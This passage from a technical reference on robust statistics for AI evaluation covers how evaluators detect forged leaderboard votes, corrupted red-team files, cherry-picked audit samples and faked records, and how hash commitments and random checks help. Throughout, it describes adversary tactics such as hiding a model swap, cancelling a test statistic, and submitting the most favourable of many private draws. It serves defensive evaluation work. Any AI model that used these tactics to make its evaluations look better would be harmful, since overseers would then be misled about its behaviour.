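The tolerance doesn't indicate whether anyone corrupted the votes. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 forged wins to 3,000 honest votes that are evenly split. With a bet of 0.2, the operator would claim a lead that withstands 810 forged votes. The claim is true because it covers only attacks of up to 810 votes and this one was larger, but it is useless to a reader who takes 810 as a sign of safety. The operator needs a separate estimate of how many votes an attacker could have forged, based on the cost of accounts or on tests of suspicious accounts. One person can control many accounts, so a tolerance of 2,000 votes doesn't mean that an attack would take 2,000 people.

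Deleted votes are a more serious gap, which Khosravi and Huo leave as an open problem. Suppose A and B have 1,500 wins each, and an insider deletes 500 of A's losses. A then has 60% of the remaining 2,500 votes, a lead certified to hold even if up to 363 votes were forged. That claim is false, because nobody forged or altered a vote and the full count is a tie. A filter that discards surprising votes could have the same effect without any bad intent, so the operator should decide which votes to exclude without looking at who won.

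Each certificate uses only direct votes between two models. This protects it from votes on other pairs, which can shift Bradley–Terry scores, but it also prevents the operator from making a claim about two models that have rarely been compared directly. The certificate doesn't guarantee the order of the Bradley–Terry scores that a leaderboard displays.

The method doesn't require a constant win rate, but if the rate changes, the certificate shows only that voters favoured A over B at some point. In one simulation, A won 60% of the first 1,000 votes and 40% afterwards. The tolerance typically took another 420 votes to fall below zero, which withdrew the claim. Khosravi and Huo offer a second version, which certifies that voters have favoured A on average so far. Its tolerance is usually slightly lower on Arena data because ties reduce it. For benchmarks, extending a claim beyond the released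 items also requires treating them as a random sample from a larger set of questions.

The paper dates from October 2026, and no reviews or replies seem to have appeared yet. Its code and results are public, so others can check the calculations. The replay uses simulated attacks because real attack logs aren't public. Its Arena votes end in August 2024, so the tolerances for today's leading models are unknown.

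## How an informed adversary weakens a test

An evaluator who publishes a corruption tolerance still needs tests for manipulation. These tests weaken as the adversary learns more, because the adversary can then make manipulated data look more like genuine data.

### The limit on every test

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Every test flags some set of possible files, so its power can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance, which means that

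false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV

where the miss rate is 1 minus the power. No choice of statistic gets around this.

Suppose a model fails 10% of items and a supplier's manipulation lowers the rate to 8%. With 100 independent items, the total variation distance between honest and manipulated files is about 0.27, so the false positive and miss rates of any test add up to at least about 73%. Flagging files with eight or fewer failures reaches this limit, but it flags 32% of honest files and misses 41% of manipulated ones. Flagging only files with five or fewer failures reduces the false positive rate to 6% but catches just 18% of manipulated files. With 1,000 items, the smallest possible sum of the two error rates drops to about 27%.

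The evaluator can collect more items, but the adversary chooses what the manipulated data looks like. If the manipulated data matches honest data in everything the evaluator records, the distance between the two distributions is zero, and no test does better than flagging files at random. Voters who copy the public ranking whenever their target model is absent from a comparison come close to matching honest data in those votes. Recording more about each item can help, because extra information never reduces the distance and may increase it.

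*Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) found that general-purpose two-sample tests, which assume no particular distribution, are also vulnerable to an adversary who targets them.

### Clipping the evidence

Honest data contains errors too, so an evaluator may want a test that ignores a small amount of corruption. Liu and Briol (2024) show that existing kernel tests of whether data fits a model are not robust to mild departures from that model.

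Suppose a supplier says that a red-team file came from version A of a model, but the evaluator suspects it came from an older version, B. Version A refuses 90% of attacks, gives partial help with 9.9% and answers 0.1% in full. Version B's figures are 80%, 15% and 5%. In an ordinary likelihood-ratio test, a refusal multiplies the evidence for B by 0.89 (0.80/0.90), partial help by 1.52 and a full answer by 50. If the evaluator rejects A when the evidence reaches 20, a rival can cause a false rejection by planting one full answer at the start of the file.

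Huber's 1965 test limits how much one record can count:

clipped ratio = max(c′, min(c″, ratio))

The cap c″ and the floor c′ depend on the corruption fraction ε that the evaluator wants to allow for. With ε = 1%, the cap in this example solves

0.99 × (0.999 + 0.05/c″) = 1

where 0.999 is the probability under A of a reply whose ratio is below the cap, and 0.05 is the probability under B of a reply whose ratio is at or above it. The cap is about 4.5, and a similar equation gives a floor of 0.90. Huber proved that, with suitable limits, no other test has better worst-case error rates. The clipped test is equivalent to an ordinary test between the two corrupted distributions that are hardest to tell apart.

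Huber did not explain how to set the rejection threshold for a chosen false positive rate. Saha and Ramdas (2024) solved this in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*. They divide each clipped ratio by an upper limit on its average value when A is true and the adversary corrupts a share ε. The evidence then can't grow on average under A, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, no matter when the evaluator stops. This holds even if the adversary chooses each corruption after seeing all earlier records.

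The allowance reduces the test's power. The table shows roughly how many records the test needs for the evidence to reach 20 when the file actually came from B. In the last column, the supplier hides B by changing as many full answers to refusals as the allowance permits.

| Corruption allowed for (ε) | Cap on one record | Records needed, no corruption | Records needed, full allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|
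| 0 | 50 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 23 | 24 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 57 | 82 |
| 3% | 1.6 | 157 | 920 |

The total variation distance between single replies from A and B is 0.10. An adversary who can alter 5% of records, half that distance, can make files from A and B follow the same distribution, so that no amount of data would distinguish them.

In Saha and Ramdas's simulations, 1% of the records came from a distribution that produces extreme values. The ordinary tests gave erratic results, while the clipped tests accumulated no false evidence. On uncorrupted data, the clipped tests accumulated evidence more slowly, though the difference shrank as ε decreased. The false records were random, so the simulations show little about how the tests perform against deliberate manipulation.

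The method also limits the corruption at each record rather than in total. In the example, two planted full answers in a row would raise the evidence just past 20. Khosravi and Huo avoid this weakness to bursts by counting corrupted records. The 2026 paper *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* develops a different sequential procedure for records with a fixed list of possible outcomes, which would include graded replies.

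### Getting ε slightly wrong

The jump from 82 to 920 records in the table suggests that the choice of ε matters a great deal. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) proves that it can matter even more. For some pairs of distributions, overestimating ε by a tiny proportion greatly increases the number of records needed, and underestimating it by a tiny proportion can make the test useless, with error rates that add up to nearly 1 as the sample grows. The paper's examples have only three possible outcomes, like the replies above, but their probabilities were chosen to produce this effect. When ε is small compared with the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p − √q)², allowing for it multiplies the number of records needed by at most a constant factor.

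Vallinayagam and colleagues also found that, up to constant factors, an evaluator needs no more data to withstand deletions than to withstand the same share of forgeries. Withstanding alterations takes no more data than withstanding twice as many forgeries. These results are useful for red-team files, where deletion is easy, but they apply only when the evaluator knows both candidate distributions.

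### Two samples with a few false records

*Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2024) provides a permutation test for an evaluator who has samples but doesn't know the distributions. The evaluator chooses r, the largest number of records an adversary could have corrupted across the two samples. The test finds the usual threshold by shuffling, then adds 2r times the most that one record can change the statistic. The factor is two because corrupted records can shift both the observed statistic and the threshold.

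In the earlier comparison, 30% of the 500 trusted prompts and 24% of the 2,000 supplied prompts were hard. With the kernel that checks whether two labels match, MMD is proportional to the gap between these shares. Changing one record in the group of 500 can change its share of hard prompts by 0.2 percentage points. Allowing for 15 corrupted records raises the threshold by 2 × 15 × 0.2, or 6 points, from about 4.3 to 10.3, so the test no longer flags the observed gap of 6 points.

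If the trusted sample is certainly intact, a simpler method works better here. The evaluator can relabel 15 supplied prompts from easy to hard, the change that makes the file look least suspicious, and compare the proportions again. The share of hard prompts in the supplied file rises only to 24.75%, and the p-value is about 0.016, so the file still fails at the 5% level. The kernel test is more cautious because it allows for corruption in either sample, but it also works on embeddings, where the least suspicious changes are harder to identify.

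Schrab and Kim proved that the smallest MMD their test can reliably detect is proportional to the larger of 1/√n and r/n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, and that no test can improve on this rate. By this measure, an allowance should have little effect on what the test can detect until r reaches about √n, which is 22 for 500 records. In the example, an allowance of only 15 was enough to hide a large deletion, so an evaluator should calculate the actual threshold rather than rely on the rate.

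### When seeing the data helps the adversary

When a test must distinguish between two known distributions, an adversary gains little from seeing the data first. Vallinayagam and colleagues found that such an adaptive adversary is about as hard to withstand as an oblivious one with a slightly larger ε.

Adaptivity can matter much more when the evaluator is looking for a shift in an unknown direction. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies records that are vectors of d numbers, as embeddings are. Honest records follow a normal distribution centred at zero, with variance 1 in every direction. Under the alternative hypothesis, the centre is at least a distance Δ from zero. For example, a supplier might switch to a different source of prompts, then corrupt a share ε of the records to hide the change.

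Without corruption, the evaluator can add up the vectors and check whether the total is unusually long. This takes about √d/Δ² records, compared with d/Δ² to estimate where the centre is. With corruption, the number of records needed against an adaptive adversary is about

max(√d/Δ², dε²/Δ⁴)

and against an oblivious one it is about

max(√d/Δ², dε³/Δ⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/Δ^(8/3), dε/Δ²))

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. In this model, even the oblivious adversary knows the test and the honest distribution.

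With 100 dimensions, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 5%, the two terms for the adaptive adversary are √d/Δ² = 10/0.01 = 1,000 and dε²/Δ⁴ = 100 × 0.0025/0.0001 = 2,500. The larger term determines the sample size, so the evaluator needs about 2,500 records. For the oblivious adversary, the formula gives 1,000. The two sample sizes differ only if ε is above about Δ/d^(1/4), which is 3.2% here.

The difference comes from what the adversary can do to the total. With 2,500 honest records in 100 dimensions, the total's squared length is about 2,500 × 100 = 250,000, and a shift of 0.1 adds about Δ²n² = 62,500. An adaptive adversary sees the total, whose length is about 500, and can cancel this increase by shifting each of 125 corrupted records half a standard deviation in the opposite direction (2 × 500 × 62.5 = 62,500). Changes this small are hard to spot. An oblivious adversary has to guess the direction of the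 random part of the total. In 100 dimensions, a guess typically has a correlation of only about 0.1 with that direction, so the same changes have about a tenth of the effect on the random part.

An oblivious adversary can still target the shift itself, but the corrupted records then vary more than honest ones in the direction of the total, and the evaluator can check for this extra variation. The evaluator must also remove suspicious records without making the remaining data depend on the corruption. Canonne and colleagues do this by splitting the records in two, designing a filter on one half and applying it to the other.

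### Where testing is impossible

Canonne and colleagues' formulas apply only when Δ is larger than ε by at least a logarithmic factor. If Δ is smaller than ε, the adversary can make the shifted and unshifted data look the same. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) also uses this idea to prove its limits.

For normally distributed data, the total variation distance gives the exact size of the largest shift an adversary can hide by altering a given share of the records.

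| Share of records altered | Largest shift the adversary can hide (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 1.35 |
| 45% | 3.3 |
| 50% | Any |

The second row shows that the example with 100 dimensions is impossible, since an adversary with 5% of the records can completely hide a shift of 0.1. The figure of 2,500 shows how the requirement grows with ε, but an evaluator can't use it to plan a test.

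The formulas for adaptive and oblivious adversaries start to differ when ε reaches about Δ/d^(1/4), and testing becomes impossible when ε reaches about Δ/5. Taken at face value, the formulas therefore imply that adaptivity matters only above about 600 dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, with Δ = 0.1 and ε = 1.5%, they give sample sizes of 22,500 records against an adaptive adversary and about 13,000 against an oblivious one.

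### Secrecy and computing time

Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping data secret could be a partial defence, because an adversary who can't see the honest records (an "oblivious" adversary) is sometimes weaker. However, their test for oblivious adversaries relies on a search that would take far too long on a large dataset. They also give a fast test, whose running time grows with the square of the input size, but it needs as many records as the adaptive formula gives.

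Two results suggest that no fast test can do much better, even against an oblivious adversary. One is a proof for low-degree algorithms, a large class of methods based on simple polynomials of the data. The other, from earlier work, shows that a better fast test would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. Researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can do this, but nobody has proved it. An evaluator with ordinary computers should therefore plan for the adaptive sample size even if the data is secret. Secrecy may still help in other ways, such as by preventing a supplier from adjusting a file to stay just inside a threshold.

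### When most of the data is corrupt

The adversary can hide larger shifts as the share of corrupted records approaches one half. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) analyses this case. At one half, the false records can form a copy of the honest data with a different centre, and nothing in the file shows which set is real.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed that data can still narrow down the answer when most of it is false. Their method returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. If 20% of the records are honest, the list might contain about five. False records that resemble the honest ones can't move an estimate far, and very different ones form separate clusters. A tester can then use a small trusted sample to pick the right candidate, and the number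 of trusted records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

For example, suppose five suppliers each send 2,000 graded attacks on the same model, and only one supplier is honest. Their files show success rates of 2%, 4%, 8%, 15% and 30%, and the true rate is 8%. An evaluator who picks the file that best fits a trusted sample will choose correctly about 72% of the time with 100 trusted attacks and about 90% with 300. The 300 attacks alone would give the success rate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 for the honest supplier's file.

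An informed supplier would report a false rate closer to the true one. If the choice were between 6% and 8%, a test using 300 trusted attacks would pick the wrong file about 23% of the time. The trusted sample still limits a successful lie to a couple of percentage points.

This example is easy because the evaluator knows which supplier each record came from. If someone pooled 1,000 results without recording their sources, and only 200 were honest, an overall success rate of 40% would be consistent with any success rate from 0% to 100% among the honest results. Embeddings may form clusters without source labels, but right-or-wrong results don't, so the evaluator needs a record of who supplied each result.

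Small trusted samples are most valuable when the data has many dimensions. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that candidate lists can produce useful estimates with far fewer trusted records than dimensions. But earlier methods gave only rough candidates, and the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data was still an open question. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) studies a setting closer to human grading, in which most crowd workers are adversarial and the others make honest mistakes. An algorithm given some verified data can still learn a threshold rule for labelling new examples. The result covers only threshold rules, so it may not extend to judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

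### How well the theory fits evaluation data

The total variation limit applies to any dataset, but an evaluator can rarely calculate it exactly. Calculating the 0.73 in the first example requires knowing both failure rates and assumes that the items are independent, but similar red-team attacks are not independent.

The mean-testing formulas are further from practice, because embeddings of real prompts vary more in some directions than in others and don't reflect changes to answers or grades. For a single pass rate, which has one dimension, the oblivious and adaptive formulas give the same sample size.

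Most of these methods also need a limit on ε in advance. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) assumes a known limit, and Schrab and Kim leave the choice of r to the user. Khosravi and Huo cite a 2024 result that, without such a limit, no useful confidence interval can remain valid at every look at the data. If access records don't provide a limit, the evaluator can run the test with several values of ε and report the largest one at which the test still rejects the innocent explanation.

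A single value of ε can also be misleading when some sources are more reliable than others. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* found that, for normal data in one dimension, an evaluator loses little by discarding records whose corruption rate exceeds a certain threshold. An evaluator with 500 results from a closely supervised grader might therefore do better not to add 5,000 from anonymous accounts. The evaluator should rank the sources by access controls and past accuracy before looking at the scores, so that the scores don't influence which data are kept.

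## When the audited party chooses the sample

The robust tests in the previous section allow for an adversary who corrupts some records. A company that chooses which of its records an auditor sees can mislead the auditor without corrupting any of them. Most research on this problem concerns fairness audits, which check whether a model treats groups of people differently.

Lafargue and colleagues describe an audit with three parties. A company holds data about many people and a model that makes a yes-or-no decision about each of them. The company gives an auditor a subset of the records, and the auditor computes a fairness metric on that subset. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or an expert appointed by a court, can demand the full dataset and check whether the subset is representative.

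Meta has been accused of something similar outside research. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about the company's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators then saw real search results that made the problem look smaller than it was.

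### How genuine records can mislead

Lafargue and colleagues mainly use a metric called the disparate impact ratio:

DI = min(p₀, p₁) / max(p₀, p₁)

Here p₀ is the share of one group that receives the favourable decision, and p₁ is the share of the other group that does. A ratio of 1 means both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate, and a common standard requires a ratio of at least 0.8. Other fairness audits use the difference between p₀ and p₁.

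Suppose a bank has decided on 10,000 loan applications and submits 1,000 of them.

| | Full dataset | Submitted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |
| Women approved | 750 of 5,000 (15%) | 145 of 500 (29%) |
| Everyone approved | 3,250 of 10,000 (32.5%) | 325 of 1,000 (32.5%) |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Every record in the sample is genuine, but the bank included too many rejected men and approved women. The share of women and the overall approval rate both match the full dataset exactly, so an authority would have to compare approval rates within each sex to detect the selection. There it is obvious. A random sample of 500 men would contain about 250 approvals, while the bank's sample contains 180, which is more than six standard deviations lower.

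An authority with everyone's decisions could also skip the comparison and compute the true ratio of 0.30 directly. Testing the sample is useful when the checker has only part of the data, or when the authority wants to show the company chose an unrepresentative sample.

### Benchmark samples selected to look fair

In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) asked whether outsiders could detect a company that publishes a hand-picked sample as evidence of fairness. Their simulated company sets how many people to include from each combination of group and decision so that approval rates are equal across groups. It then looks for the sample meeting this condition whose other features most closely match the full dataset, measured by Wasserstein distance.

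Their theoretical result concerns a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the checker receives an honest random sample or a selected one, and the checker guesses which it is. The checker's advantage is the difference between the probability of a correct guess and one half. For a checker who knows the true distribution and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a feature with, for example, a normal distribution, the theorem gives

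advantage ≤ K × W / C + a term that quickly vanishes as K grows

where K is the number of records, W is the Wasserstein distance between selected and honest samples, and C depends on how spread out the feature is. Making W small therefore limits what the test can achieve. But the limit rises with K, so the theorem doesn't rule out detection in a large sample. Fukuchi and colleagues argue that any realistic checker would do even worse, since the one in the theorem knows the whole distribution. That follows only for checkers who use the same test on the same features. Someone who also knew the decisions could do much better.

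In their first experiment, applicants have incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. A lender approves members of one group with incomes above 0.3 and members of the other with incomes above 0.5, so the approval rates are 70% and 50%. The lender selects 200 of 1,000 applicants to show a checker. The checker has the incomes and groups of 200 other applicants, but not the lender's decisions on them, and runs three tests comparing the two samples' incomes, one overall and one within each group. When the lender aimed for a 60% approval rate in both groups, the gap in the sample's approval rates fell from 20 points to less than 10. Each test flagged the sample about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

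This result depends heavily on the samples being small. If 60% of the favoured group in the selected sample is approved, the other 40% must have incomes below 0.3, but only 30% of that group does in reality. The two income curves therefore differ by at least 0.10, however carefully the lender selects. With about 100 people from the group in each dataset, the test flags the sample only if the gap reaches 0.19. With 1,000 in each, the threshold would be only 0.06, and the test would catch the selection more than 95% of the time. A lender whose decisions were partly random would be harder to catch, because it could pick approved and rejected applicants with the same incomes.

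Fukuchi and colleagues also used two real datasets. COMPAS contains risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida, and Adult contains US census records for predicting who has a high income. On COMPAS, they selected 2,000 of 4,000 records and compared them with 1,278 others. At the best setting, the selected sample was as close to the comparison data as a random sample was. They measured only this distance because they found formal tests on several features at once too weak to be useful.

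An authority with the full dataset, including decisions, is much harder to fool. When Lafargue and colleagues applied the 2019 method to the Adult data, only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven of their tests. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 2019 method always aims for equal approval rates and can't target a smaller improvement, which would be easier to hide.

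### Samples that change an explanation

Laberge and colleagues studied an audit in which the company can't hide the disparity, because it has already shared the model's predictions for everyone. The company can still argue that the disparity has an acceptable cause. For a job that involves carrying heavy objects, a model might favour men because it uses strength, but not sex, as an input.

To check this, the auditor uses SHAP, a tool that divides the difference between two groups' average predictions into a contribution from each feature. SHAP needs complete records, which the company provides for only a subset of each group (200 people per group in the main experiments). The simulated company draws one group's subset honestly. It selects the other so that the sensitive feature, such as sex or race, appears to contribute little, while keeping the subset's predictions close to those for the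 whole group.

The auditor checks each subset's predictions against those of the full set with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a Wald test, which here compares averages, and corrects for the number of tests. The procedure was calibrated, with a false positive rate between 3.8% and 5.0% on honest subsets, but it consistently failed to detect the selection across 46 attacks. The attacks reduced the sensitive feature's contribution by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and a dataset of bank customers, and about 50% on Adult and a dataset of crime in US communities.

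The low detection rate partly results from the attack's design. For each candidate way of selecting records, the simulated company drew 100 samples, ran the auditor's own test on them, and rejected the candidate if the test caught too many. The auditor also looked only at predictions, which the company had deliberately kept normal. The experiments therefore show that a known test on one variable gives little protection, but not how well the attack would work against an auditor who could also compare other features.

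### Seven datasets and seven tests

Lafargue and colleagues gave the authority more information. Their seven datasets were Adult, five others built from US population data, and a synthetic dataset of bank-account fraud. They trained a neural network to make the decisions in each, then audited 5,000 people from Adult and 20,000 from each of the others. The company submitted data on 10% or 20% of these people.

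The authority ran seven tests at the 5% level. Six of them used three measures of difference, each applied once to all the variables and once to group and decision alone. The measures were the Wasserstein distance, maximum mean discrepancy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the share of one kind of record in the sample and q is its share in the full dataset. The seventh was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the decisions.

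Some of the simulated attacks invented or altered records, while others only reweighted real people or replaced one real person with another. The attacks that changed records achieved nothing on three of the datasets, mainly because the Kullback–Leibler tests rejected every sample. Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if a sample contains a kind of record that the full dataset lacks, so it is well suited to catching invented records but has no such advantage against a sample of genuine ones.

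To find the fairest sample that could pass, Lafargue and colleagues aimed for a ratio of 1, drew 100 samples and ran all the tests on them. If no suitable sample passed, they lowered the target by 0.05 and tried again. The table shows the best result from the attacks that used only genuine records.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
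| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank-account fraud | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

On four of the seven datasets, no undetected sample came near the 0.8 standard. The Adult ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.54, a large distortion, but a company submitting that sample would still fail the audit. The income and travel-time data started fairly close to 0.8, so a small change was enough to pass.

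The bank-fraud data is the worrying case because a very unfair model could appear perfectly fair. Only about 1% of its decisions are positive, so a sample of 2,000 people contains about 20 positive decisions. If the two groups were the same size, a true ratio of 0.35 would split those 20 about 15 to 5, and moving five from the first group to the second would make the ratio 1. Such a small change barely affects a statistic computed over the whole sample.

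The tests may also look stronger here than they would be in practice. A sample failed if any one of the seven tests rejected it, and seven independent tests at the 5% level would flag about 30% of honest samples. These tests overlap, so the figure is probably lower. But an authority that corrected for the number of tests would need stronger evidence to flag a sample, and some fairer-looking samples would then pass.

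### Why repeated private draws defeat a fixed threshold

The company has the full dataset, and Lafargue and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that it also knows the authority's tests. It could then run those tests before submitting anything. When a fairer-looking sample passed, the median number of draws before the first success was only four, though the average was about 11.

Suppose a test catches 90% of manipulated samples. If the company draws 30 of them independently, the chance that the test would catch all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. There is therefore about a 96% chance that at least one passes, and the company submits that one. The authority sees a single sample with an unremarkable p-value and has no record of the other 29.

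To reduce the company's chance of success to 5%, the test would have to catch 99.8% of manipulated samples. Changing the threshold could achieve this, but if the statistic is roughly normal and the original one-sided test had a 5% false positive rate, the new threshold would flag about half of all honest samples. Using a larger sample is much better. A sample about 2.4 times as large would catch 99.8% while keeping the false positive rate at 5%. Even against 1,000 draws, the sample would need to be only about 3.6 times as large as the original.

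A company may not need to bias its draws if it can take many random samples and submit a favorable one. In the bank-fraud illustration with equal groups and 20 positive decisions, about 5% of random samples have a ratio of at least 0.8 by chance, so a company that drew 30 samples would have a 78% chance of getting at least one. If the sample size doubled, giving 40 positive decisions, only about 0.7% of random samples would reach 0.8, and the chance of getting at least one in 30 draws would fall to 19%.

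*The Leaderboard Illusion* found private model variants on Chatbot Arena, which raise the same problem with models in place of samples. A leaderboard operator who knows the number of variants can require stronger evidence before announcing a lead. In an audit, however, the company passes when the authority fails to find evidence against it, so requiring stronger evidence would help the company. The authority also rarely knows how many samples the company drew.

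### Taking the choice away

The most direct remedy is for the auditor to draw the sample at random from a complete list of records, so that the company can't pick favourable records or discard an unlucky draw. If the company supplies the list, it should commit to it before the draw, and the auditor needs to check that nothing is missing. Lafargue and colleagues advise against letting the company choose freely and recommend that auditors keep the right to see the full dataset or request additional samples.

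Lafargue and colleagues found that a larger sample was the most effective defence when the auditor can't control the draw. They also recommend combining tests that respond to different kinds of change. But adding tests has limits, since removing both maximum mean discrepancy tests barely changed the results, except that the highest undetected ratio on the larger bank-fraud samples rose from 0.80 to 0.85. An authority with the full data would probably gain more from testing the metric itself, by drawing thousands of random samples of the same size as the company's and counting how many have a ratio at least as high.

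Choosing the sample doesn't stop a company from changing its answers once it sees which records the auditor picked. Godinot and colleagues show how few changes this can take. In a sample of 400 people, half from each group, changing one decision shifts the gap between approval rates by half a percentage point, so two changes hide a full point. An auditor can include some people for whom it already knows the model's usual decision. If there are k of these, and the company changes m of n answers, the probability that the auditor notices is

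1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check as a check. With 50 perfectly disguised checks, the auditor would notice two changes in 400 only 22% of the time. Hiding a gap of 20 points would require 40 changes, and the auditor would notice those more than 99% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit sample inside a much larger set. The company must give the model's decision for everyone in the larger set, and a cryptographic method called private information retrieval lets the auditor look up the decisions it wants without the company learning which ones. They prove that the company then has to change far more answers to hide the same disparity, which makes the manipulation easier to catch. The company could still mislead the auditor by hand-picking the larger set, because the method only addresses changed answers.

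### From fairness audits to language models

The argument about repeated draws applies to any audit in which the developer can privately check a sample before submitting it. A developer with a large file of attempted attacks could draw many subsets and submit the one with the lowest attack success rate.

How well the authority can detect this depends on what it knows about the remaining attacks. In the example at the start of this reference, a supplier had a file of 1,000 attacks with 80 successes and submitted 240 of them, including only 10 successes. An authority that knew all the outcomes would expect about 19 successes in a random sample of 240, and the chance of 10 or fewer is about 1%. If it could see only the prompts of the other 760 attacks, it would be like the outsider in Fukuchi and colleagues' loan experiment. The supplier could then choose failed attacks with typical prompts,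 and the authority might find nothing wrong when it compared prompts.

Selection is also harder to hide in a single success rate than in a disparate impact ratio. A sample chosen to lower the success rate always has a smaller overall share of successes than the full file, while the bank in the loan example could improve its ratio without changing the overall approval rate. Other claims that compare groups are similarly vulnerable. If a developer says that its model refuses harmful requests equally often in English and Thai, a selected sample could support this while matching the full file's overall refusal rate and mix of languages. The authority would need to compare the sample's refusal rate in each language with the full file's.

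The closest evidence on unstructured data comes from images. Lafargue and colleagues tested models that classified photographs of celebrities as attractive or not, comparing people with and without heavy makeup. The true ratios were about 0.35. The authority compared the images using features from image-recognition networks, much as an evaluator might compare prompts using embeddings. With 10% samples, the highest undetected ratio was at least 0.8 in 17 of 18 combinations of attack and test. With 20% samples, it never exceeded 0.7. Manipulation was easiest to hide when the authority used the smallest of the three networks.

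Lafargue and colleagues tested tables and photographs but not text, for which they suggest starting with embeddings from BERT, an older language model. Their detection rates can't be assumed to hold for prompts. Red-team records come in families of similar attacks, so honest samples vary more. Language models can also give different replies to the same prompt, so a mismatch on one of Godinot and colleagues' disguised checks would be weaker evidence of tampering than for a classifier that always gives the same answer. An evaluator could measure both effects by taking a complete red-team file, selecting misleading subsets from it, and counting how many pass the planned tests.

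## Checks that work when someone else runs the pipeline

An authority that compares a company's sample with the full dataset needs the full dataset to be genuine. If the company produced that dataset, it can falsify all 10,000 loan decisions and then draw an honest random sample of the false ones. The sample would pass every test in the previous section because it matches the full dataset. A developer that tests its own model is often in this position, since it collects the attacks, runs the model, stores the replies, grades them and writes the report.

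To catch such a developer, the evaluator needs something the developer cannot control or predict. This could be a random draw made after the developer has finalized its records, or an item whose expected result only the evaluator knows.

### What an adversary controls at each stage

| Stage | What an adversary there can do | Checks that lose their basis |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Invent records, or leave some out before anyone counts them | Comparing a sample with the full file |
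| Storage | Change or delete records later | Regrading, if the stored replies may also be false |
| Execution | Run a different model, or change its settings during the test | Replaying attacks through the supplier's own service |
| Grading | Relabel results, or provide a biased grader | Running the supplier's grader again |
| Reporting | Leave out unfavourable runs | p-values and corruption tolerances, which assume that the report includes every run |

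Checks at one stage can miss tampering at another. If a supplier runs a stricter version of its model during the test, the stored replies are real outputs and the labels fit them, so a second grader finds nothing wrong. Replaying the attacks through the supplier's service would only reach the stricter version again. For an open model, the evaluator can compare the service's replies with text generated from the published weights, as Gao and colleagues did, but a closed model has no published weights to compare against.

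Splitting the stages between parties limits what each can fake. A supplier that runs the model but never sees the answer keys can still fake replies, though it can't fake correct ones without solving the problems. This helps less with red-team data, because a fake refusal is easy to write.

### Commitment followed by random checks

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one under a modern function such as SHA-256. An evaluator can use this to stop a supplier from changing its records after learning which ones the evaluator will inspect:

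1. The supplier numbers its records, adds a random string to each so that nobody can guess its content from the hash, and hashes them.
2. The supplier publishes one combined hash and the number of records.
3. The evaluator draws record numbers at random.
4. The supplier hands over those records, and the evaluator recomputes the hashes and inspects the contents. A record that the supplier can't produce counts as altered.

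The combined hash usually comes from a Merkle tree, which hashes the records' hashes in pairs until only one is left. The supplier can prove that a record belongs to a committed set of a million by sending only about 20 other hashes. The evaluator never has to see the rest of the file, which matters if the file contains working attacks.

If the supplier altered a share ε of the records, the probability that n random checks include at least one altered record is

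1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If 1% of the records in a large set have been altered, and each alteration is recognisable on inspection, an evaluator who checks 299 records at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. If 0.1% have been altered, the evaluator needs to check about 3,000. The size of the set hardly matters unless the set is small. For example, 258 checks are enough for a file of 1,000 records with 10 altered.

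The evaluator can check fewer records by looking only for enough tampering to change the conclusion. In the earlier example of a model that scored 72% on 1,000 items, the claim that it scores at least 70% holds after 20 alterations but can fail after 21. Those 21 records are 2.1% of the file, so 142 random checks would have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

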